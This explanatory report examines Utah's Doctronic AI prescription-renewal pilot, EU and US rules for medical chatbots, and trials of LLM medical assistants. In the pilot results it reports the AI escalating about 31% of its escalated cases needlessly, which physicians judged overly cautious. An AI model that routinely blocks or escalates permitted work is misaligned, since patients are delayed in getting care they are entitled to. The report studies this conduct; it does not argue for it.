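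The agreement lists 192 permitted drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes tablets and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Methotrexate isn't on the list, so Doctronic's AI may not renew it at any dose.

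The exclusion of drugs that need monitoring is not strict. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself describes kidney tests as relevant, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid tests.

### How does a request move through the checks?

An outside company first verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard. The patient then photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the verified identity. If it can't, it rejects the request and gives the patient an address for technical support.

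Next, the software queries Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. It also checks for interactions with the patient's other medicines and supplements.

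The AI then compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or escalates the case. It must escalate if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a complication. Patients can ask for a human review at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and send it back to a Doctronic physician. A model judge also reviews every conversation.

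This sequence is reasonable and includes most of the safeguards that researchers propose, but several of its checks depend on the same two sources, the dispensing record and the patient's account. The memorandum describes how these checks could fail together. A doctor may stop a drug at a recent visit while the prescription remains active in the dispensing data. The bottle would then match the Surescripts record, and only the patient could reveal the mistake.

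### What does the threshold of 250 count?

Doctronic's physicians check the AI's decisions in three phases, and published accounts differ about when the first phase ends. Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, while Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacy magazine, reported that they would review the first 250 requests. The signed agreement specifies the first 250 patients to go through the system, whatever drugs they take.

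The state has since changed the threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group and the office's approval. The office describes the old threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, which differs slightly from the signed agreement because one patient can renew several drugs.

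This is an improvement. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, and the class for blood thinners and similar drugs contains only five. If 2% of the first 250 patients had been renewing one of those five drugs, physicians would have checked these renewals for only about five patients before the AI could send them to pharmacies by itself. If the new groups match the nine classes, physicians must now check 250 prescriptions in that class and 2,250 across all nine.

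A group could still qualify mostly on aspirin, because aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger blood thinner. Even 250 prescriptions with no errors would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1%.

Under the original agreement, the second phase covers the next 1,000 patients, and physicians must review every decision after the renewal has gone to the pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes this phase as a 10% sample. In the third phase, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the whole system once a year.

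At these rates, physicians could take months to find a rare defect. Suppose ten renewals a month are unsafe. The chance that a random 5% sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so physicians would wait two and a half months on average to see the first. With a 10% sample, the chance is about 65%. These figures apply only if physicians recognise the error on sight.

### What did the first five months show?

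In May 2026, the state released results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the percentages, which this table converts to cases per 1,000 requests.

| AI's decision | Physician's verdict | Cases per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
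| Escalate (28%) | Escalation was appropriate (69% of these) | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

Reviewers judged that about 19% of all requests needed a physician, and the AI escalated 28%. In its data sheet, reported by TechTarget, the office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That seems right while physicians are reading every case.

When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The second review could raise this agreement rate but not lower it, because only disagreements went to the second physician. A second physician would probably also have objected to some of the 655 cases that the first one approved.

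The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, which had an interest in the outcome, though they may still have been honest and careful. They also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient had forgotten to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician would both have missed it, and that would have counted as agreement. Earlier experiments found that physicians often accept a model's wrong advice, so agreement in 91% of cases doesn't mean the AI was 91% accurate.

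Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the sample was small. If it had covered 250 requests, for example, the 91% would have come from 180 recommendations, with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

The data are somewhat reassuring. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic had scored its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and none of the reported cases was worse than "minor-to-moderate". A physician had to authorise every renewal, so these results reflect the AI and the physicians working together.

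### Who objected, and how did the state reply?

An outside red-teaming report identified potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse in Doctronic's system. The office replied on its status page that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances. The reply is relevant because a chatbot that gives a bad answer can't necessarily send a bad prescription. But red-teamers study atypical users, and a ban on controlled substances wouldn't stop someone from obtaining an unsafe supply of a permitted drug.

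In a March commentary, legal scholars found no plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's results, according to Stanford Law School's summary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). They also warned that patients could lose a useful contact with their doctors, who often use an expiring prescription as a reason to call them in for a check-up.

The strongest protest came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which regulates the state's doctors. In a letter on 20 April, it called for the program's immediate suspension. Its members argued that every renewal requires a new clinical judgement, because a patient may have developed side effects or may no longer benefit from the drug. The company and the state had agreed to share performance results with the board, but they did not consult it first, and its members learned of the agreement only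 after the service was live.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. The department also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to examine the data and future proposals.

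This answers the demand for suspension fairly well but not the underlying objection. Physician approval is part of the first phase, and the program is meant to test whether the AI can work without it. In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made a point similar to the board's, writing that renewal is not low-risk administrative work.

### Does the AI need the patient's full record?

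In its memorandum of 6 May, the office took seriously the critics' main medical concern, that a dispensing record leaves out things a full record can show, such as a recent blood test, a pregnancy or a new kidney problem. The office pointed out that emergency doctors often lack the full record too, and that Utah pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills without one. But it conceded that the comparison is limited, because emergency doctors can examine the patient and because a patient's history matters most in chronic illness, which Doctronic's service is for.

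The office considered requiring access to the patient's record, with a free telehealth visit as the alternative. It rejected this because some patients have no regular doctor, and they may benefit most from easy renewals. One estimate puts the share of Utah adults without a regular doctor at 22%. Missed medicines also do harm, contributing to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States by an estimate the memorandum cites. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a visit, and note why any patients decline.

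One of the office's arguments for this softer rule is weak. It reasoned that compulsory access to the record would add little safety, partly because a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. But that review is temporary, and the record would matter more once it ended. A stricter rule for the second phase would have addressed this problem without limiting access during the first.

The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and adding questions for patients on three blood thinners. Before each renewal, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, such as unusual bruising, and about new painkillers and planned operations. If a patient answered yes to any question, the case would go to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and regular visits to a physician.

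A patient who describes her bleeding in words that a keyword rule would miss might well say yes to a direct question.

### Where did the pilots stand at the end of 2026?

Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. The state had set up a working group with the licensing board and begun an independent evaluation, according to Fierce Healthcare. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the board, also lists the evaluation among the changes to the pilot, but doesn't name the evaluator or give results.

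The original 12 months ended in late October 2026. In answers published that week, the office said it would have to decide on any continuation, and it announced neither an extension nor a move to the second phase. It confirmed that it had removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from Doctronic's list. On 4 November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the Doctronic program despite the criticism. It is unclear from these accounts whether physicians were still approving every renewal in December.

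Meanwhile, the state had authorised other companies. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) reported in April that Legion Health had signed an agreement covering psychiatric drugs that a clinician had already prescribed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes this agreement as narrower than Doctronic's. Both last 12 months and begin with human review, but Legion Health's covers only maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety.

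Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on 5 October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions and screen patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will draw up pelvic-floor exercise plans. Nolla Health's AI can choose a new acne treatment, which the renewal services cannot do.

Officials seem to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, HealthDay reported. That oversight partly solves the problem of a company's own doctors checking its product.

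### Which connections are visible?

The best-documented connection is between clinicians' objections and changes to the drug list. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards questioned several drugs. In May the office proposed removing flecainide, and by October it had done so. The bleeding questions are harder to trace. The slides mention a "clarification of process on certain drugs", and the office's October summary of contract changes doesn't mention the questions. Neither document shows whether the AI must ask them of a patient on apixaban.

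Physicians' disagreements also reach the people who run the system. Doctronic has to report agreement rates every month, along with complaints, trends its doctors have noticed and a random sample of anonymised cases. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, based on the escalations its physicians found overly cautious. This would save patients time, but the tuned system would differ from the one the physicians had reviewed. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count of 250 after a change, or to turn disagreements into permanent tests.

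The public record mostly doesn't show how failed tests lead to new safeguards. The office acknowledged the red-teaming report but didn't describe any repair or retest, and the Doctronic agreement doesn't require adversarial testing. For Nolla and Expect Fitness, by contrast, the office says independent organisations will stress-test the safeguards.

The limits are also incomplete. The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as the share of requests the AI approves and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass marks. The approval rate doesn't measure safety, since a system that missed risks would approve more requests. For the newer treatment pilots, the office requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI, and no missed case in which a fixed rule should have stopped the treatment. Doctronic's early results would fail the 95% requirement at 91% or pass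 it at 97%, depending on whether the second physician's opinion counts. The state should decide whether it counts before looking at the next results.

The most serious gap is in incident handling. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, and the state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. But the signed agreement, which covers blood thinners, sets no deadline for reporting an injury and names no event that automatically pauses the AI. If the company waited for its monthly report, a defect that caused two wrong renewals a day could produce about 60 before the state heard of it, minus any that physicians caught. Utah later set stricter rules for Nolla and Expect Fitness, including for acne cream. Both companies must report a severe injury or critical failure within 24 hours, and their systems then return to full human review.

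## What do laws and regulators require?

Utah set Doctronic's duties in a contract, but most developers have to follow general laws, and their duties depend heavily on what they say the product is for. For example, a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms is a medical device in both the European Union and the United States if the company tells patients it can diagnose them, but probably isn't if the company offers it as a sleep and fitness coach.

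The table gives the status of the main rules in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them | Law, but the duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU medical-device law | Device makers | In force |
| US medical-device law | Device makers | In force, though the official guidance on it isn't binding |
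| California and New York laws on companion chatbots | Companies that operate them | In force |
| Illinois law on AI therapy | Anyone offering therapy in the state | In force |
| International guidance on AI in industrial control | Nobody | Advice only |

### How does a chatbot become high-risk in Europe?

The AI Act places most of its safety duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk under product law or because its use is on a list. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces the product test. The AI must be a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

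Software can be a medical device, the European Commission (2025) notes in a proposal to revise medical-device law. The Commission ranks devices in four classes, from I (low risk) to III (high risk). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in class IIa or above, where an outside assessment is compulsory. A symptom checker would therefore normally be high-risk, whether patients or doctors use it.

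The Act's Annex III lists the uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as exam scoring, CV sorting and safety components in critical infrastructure. Annex III also covers emergency triage, so a chatbot that decides which patients an emergency department sees first would qualify both ways.

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

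Products already on sale may have much longer to comply. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. A symptom checker launched in July 2028 could stay exempt for years, and its maker would have a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the product safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

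The duties for medical devices may also change before they start. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), an analysis of May's provisional deal, contrasts the full exemption for machinery with a more limited arrangement for devices. The final text gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mainly gave Brussels more time. She is right about the delay, but it is harder to judge whether the Act demands too much while the standards that would specify what its duties require in practice are still missing.

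### When does the FDA treat a chatbot as a device?

American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software for clinicians from the definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets that exclusion in guidance issued on 29 January, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

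- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a test result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

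A symptom-checking chatbot for patients fails the third criterion. It might meet all four if it instead gave doctors a list of possible diagnoses with its sources.

Urgency also matters, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease for a doctor to consider. But it will oversee the software as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which analyzes the version issued earlier in January, the law firm Covington complains that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Examples like the 24-hour prediction help, but they don't settle whether a decision due the same afternoon is time-critical.

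The FDA also no longer enforces device rules for software that gives a single answer, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But a model can be wrong about whether there are alternatives, and a doctor who sees only one diagnosis may find it harder to think of another.

Even when a chatbot is a medical device, the FDA may choose not to enforce its device rules. Its policy on mobile medical apps lists low-risk functions for which it doesn't currently intend to enforce them, such as using a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and when to see a doctor. The FDA wrote the policy with much simpler software in mind, and it is unclear how far it covers a chatbot that can discuss anything a patient types.

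Covington also criticises the guidance for not addressing consumer-facing tools and AI. The current version does classify recommendations to patients as device functions, but it mostly refers developers to older policies for the details. One of these covers the clinical evaluation of medical software. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its guidance with the same title on 7 January, three weeks before publishing the current version.

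Companies that want to avoid medical device rules can present a product as a wellness tool. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises them to limit their claims, marketing and features to wellness and avoid anything that implies diagnosis or medical management. For the chatbot, that would mean discussing a user's tiredness without suggesting anaemia as the cause.

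The table shows how the same underlying model could lead to five different sets of duties.

| Version of the chatbot | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches people on sleep and fitness | Usually neither a device nor high-risk | Outside device rules if the company avoids medical claims |
| Tells patients what may be wrong and how soon to seek care | Device; normally high-risk from August 2028 | Device, but the FDA may not enforce the rules |
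| Gives doctors possible diagnoses, with sources | Device; normally high-risk from August 2028 | Probably not a device |
| Decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first | Device and a listed use; probably high-risk from December 2027 | Device |
| Answers questions on any subject, including health | Usually neither a device nor high-risk | Usually not a device if the company doesn't offer diagnosis |

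The European Union has settled which assessment procedure applies to a system that is high-risk in both ways, but apparently not which starting date does, so the date for the emergency version is uncertain. On a literal reading of the law, the earlier date applies.

### Which safeguards must a developer build?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage risks for as long as a high-risk system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and also covers risks that come to light after sale. For the symptom checker, an obvious risk would be advising someone with a heart attack to rest at home. The provider must first try to reduce the risk through design, then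 control whatever it can't remove.

Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect the system against attacks, including inputs designed to make it fail. The article also mentions redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to achieve robustness. This comes close to requiring a layered framework, but the article does not require the layers to fail independently, so a provider could add a second model judge that misses most of the same emergencies as the first.

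From 2 December 2026, a European Union regulation bans AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a general image generator could foreseeably produce such material, its provider must have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent it. The regulation's preamble lists possible measures, including refusal training, checks on prompts, content filters and abuse detection. Under the preamble, providers should also correct misuse they observe, including circumvention of the safeguards. The EU's articles on high-risk AI contain no comparable list for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

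American state laws have focused on suicide. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report the number of referrals each year. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human.

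Neither state sets the share of at-risk users that the protocol must detect, so a company whose alert reached half of them might comply as fully as one whose alert reached nearly all. Regulators can't use California's referral counts to tell which company detects more of these users, because a rise could come from better detection, more false alarms or more users in distress.

### Who tests the system, and what counts as a pass?

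The EU AI Act (*Article 9*, European Commission) requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Defining the thresholds in advance stops a provider from lowering them after a disappointing result, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds itself.

If 10,000 people use the symptom checker in a month and 200 of them have an emergency, the chatbot could miss 20 emergencies and still pass a 90% threshold, but only two if the threshold were 99%. The provider proposes the threshold and has to justify it as appropriate. A single number for all medical software would make little sense, since missing a heart attack is much worse than missing a cold. Regulators could still set a minimum for a narrow task such as recognising emergencies, as Utah did when it required 95% agreement with physicians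 in its newer treatment pilots.

The Act also doesn't require anyone outside the company to try to make the system fail. For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. The European Union says that, among the listed uses, it currently needs to define categories of outside assessor only for biometric systems.

Medical devices get more scrutiny. A notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, examines the provider's documents and quality system. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This is an external check, but a notified body that is satisfied with the paperwork has no duty to run adversarial tests on the chatbot. Bodies that already assess devices must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin.

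The FDA similarly reviews evidence that the maker submits. It can ask for more, but it doesn't generally require an independent red team. A maker can therefore choose the test cases, run the tests and write the report, as long as the regulator finds the result persuasive.

### What must human overseers be able to do?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias (*Article 14 Human oversight*). Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

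These conditions are sensible, but they concern what overseers are able to do. The Act doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. The trial with AI-trained physicians suggested that awareness alone is weak protection.

The European Union has also relaxed the duty to train staff in using AI. Organisations must now support the development of "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that organisations using high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

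In the United States, FDA regulation of a product can depend on whether a human reviews its output. The exemption for software that advises doctors therefore relies on doctors to be an effective safeguard.

To reduce automation bias, the FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the software and the results of its validation studies in language the doctor can understand. It also recommends that the software show which facts about the patient led to the recommendation and flag missing or unexpected inputs, which would help reviewers notice omissions they tend to overlook.

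Illinois has stricter rules for therapy. Since August 2025, licensed professionals there may use AI for administrative and some supporting work, but the AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions independently. A professional must review and approve any treatment plan the AI drafts. Offering therapy directly to people in Illinois through a chatbot would break the law, even if the chatbot performed well in tests.

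### What happens after an update or an injury?

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for these plans, but the European Union has replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. A hospital chatbot and a recruitment tool can therefore have quite different plans, but this may make them harder to compare.

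Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus did not delay the part of the Act that contains it. However, the rules that define a high-risk system have not yet taken effect, so Article 72 seems to have nothing to apply to yet.

The AI Act allows 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death. EU law already sets the same limits for medical devices, while American device makers usually have 30 days. These are maximums, and a responsible company would stop a dangerous product much sooner.

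Updates are a harder problem for device regulators, who traditionally approve a fixed product. In the United States, a maker can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A maker that follows the authorised plan can make those changes without a new application.

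Suppose the symptom checker's maker expects a new version of its language model every six months. The maker's plan might allow the new version only for the same patients and the same kinds of advice. Before each release, the maker would test the new version on 2,000 hidden cases, including 400 emergencies. The new version would have to recognise at least 388 of the emergencies (97%) and do no noticeably worse than before for any language group. If it recognised only 380 emergencies, the maker would have to keep the old version.

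These plans partly make up for the lack of thresholds in the law. The FDA doesn't set one pass mark for all symptom checkers, but once it authorises a maker's plan, the maker may release updates that meet the plan's figures without seeking authorisation again. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

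A plan works only for changes that the device maker knows about and can describe, so it can't cover silent substitutions like those Yang found. To prevent them, the maker would need to either fix the model's version by contract or run its own copy of the model. Switching to another company's model would probably be too broad a change for a plan, because it might alter almost every answer.

### Should a language model make safety decisions in a factory?

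In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published non-binding joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. The agencies advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They also recommend planning for the AI to fail and keeping humans responsible for important decisions.

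A waterworks that followed this advice could let a language model summarise maintenance records or suggest pump settings, but a conventional controller would determine whether the pressure was safe. The advice is much clearer than anything in the medical rules, and easier to carry out because engineers already have reliable controllers for pressure.

Under European Union law, the waterworks' duties would depend on whether the model is a "safety component". The Omnibus narrowed this term to exclude systems that only assist users or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. If a separate controller blocks every unsafe pump setting, the model's supplier could argue that a bad suggestion endangers nobody. The controller would then reduce the supplier's legal duties as well as the danger. That seems reasonable if the controller is independent, but the supplier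 is the first to judge whether it is.

The European Union has exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

### General assistants that people use as doctors

The largest gap concerns products that people use for medical advice but that companies don't sell for diagnosis. A wrong answer about chest pain is as dangerous from a general assistant as from a dedicated symptom checker, but device law and the AI Act's high-risk duties usually don't apply to the general assistant because it has no stated medical purpose. OpenAI, for example, said at launch that ChatGPT Health wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. Researchers found that in emergencies it often recommended less urgent care than physicians did.

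Relying on a product's stated purpose is defensible. If every system that could answer a medical question counted as a medical device, search engines and word processors with built-in assistants might need approval too. Companies might then make their assistants refuse all health questions, which would leave some people without any advice. But a disclaimer is weak evidence of how people will use a product, especially one that invites them to upload their medical records.

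Some other rules do apply to general assistants. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The European Union has also given its AI Office sole responsibility for supervising assistants built by the same company as the underlying model. That responsibility excludes AI related to medical devices, so if a company turned its general assistant into a symptom checker, national authorities would supervise it instead.

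A general assistant with a persistent memory and a friendly manner might count as a companion chatbot under California law. Its operator would then have to respond to suicidal messages, but would have no similar duty to recognise a heart attack.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. This requirement would suit general assistants well, because asking one about chest pain is a highly foreseeable misuse. But a general assistant usually isn't a high-risk system, because its provider never said it was for medical advice.

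## What evidence would show that a framework works?

Regulators mostly let developers choose their own tests and pass marks. A developer can report that its output filter catches 99% of planted errors, but a hospital that buys the product may still not know whether its patients will be safer.

Evidence that a framework works can come at four levels: a component passes its test, the assembled system passes its test, the people using it make better decisions, and fewer people come to harm. The table applies these levels to the methotrexate app.

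| Level | Question | Typical study | Why a good result may not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Does the interval rule block daily orders? | Run the rule on a set of orders | Other orders may be dangerous for other reasons |
| Assembled system | Do dangerous orders get past all the automatic checks? | Run the whole app on test requests | Real patients and clinicians may not behave like the testers |
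| Decisions | Do clinicians approve fewer wrong orders with the app? | Compare clinicians with and without it | The errors they avoid may be mostly harmless ones |
| Harm | Do fewer patients get hurt? | Follow patients for weeks or months | Injuries may be too rare to count |

A programmer can run a component test in minutes and repeat it after every change. A study of injuries may take a year, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Developers therefore need the quicker tests, but these can't replace the slower studies.

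### Good models that didn't help their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial published in February 2026, compared models working alone with people using the same models. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

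The researchers assigned 997 participants to one of three models and told the other 301, the controls, to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the controls searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant answered one or two scenarios, which produced 600 responses for each model and 600 for the controls.

Participants who used a model chose the right response at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the controls. They named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time, compared with just under half for the controls. The models did far better when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly.

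| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right response when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Some of the loss happened because participants left out symptoms. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models' advice also varied. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

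Some participants also missed the right condition after the model had mentioned it. The model typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of the listed conditions correct. Most members of the public can't judge which of two possible diagnoses is likelier, though a doctor usually can.

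Common substitutes for human participants didn't predict these failures. Some models scored above 80% on related medical exam questions while their users scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did. Automated audits that use simulated patients can still find bad replies, but they are poor predictors of what a real patient will do next.

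The trial used models from 2024, and its participants weren't ill or frightened. Newer models might produce better questions and clearer advice. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical exams but doubt that this alone will help users. The conversation caused most of the poor result in naming conditions, but only part of it in choosing a response, because the models' own choices were also mediocre.

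### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Trained clinicians should be better than the public at using a model's advice. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, gave its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that checks their work. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year qualification and often work without a senior colleague to ask.

AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert appears over the record, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but still makes every decision.

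*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool. Penda had randomly given access to half of the clinicians in each of its clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group each came from. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

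Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9, reductions of about 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points. If 5.5 points is 16% of the original rate, clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits. The same calculation gives about 55% for treatment errors. Because errors were this common, a few thousand visits were enough to detect the improvement.

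The physicians rated notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group weren't feeling better. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the calls.

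### A trial that counted treatment failures

Penda then took part in a randomised trial with a more demanding outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each treatment had failed.

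Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinical officers had AI Consult, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after statistical adjustment the odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77).

Such a reversal can happen when the groups are split unevenly between clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers, not patients, and the Zimmerman clinic ended up with 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. The next table shows the effect with two invented clinics.

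| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

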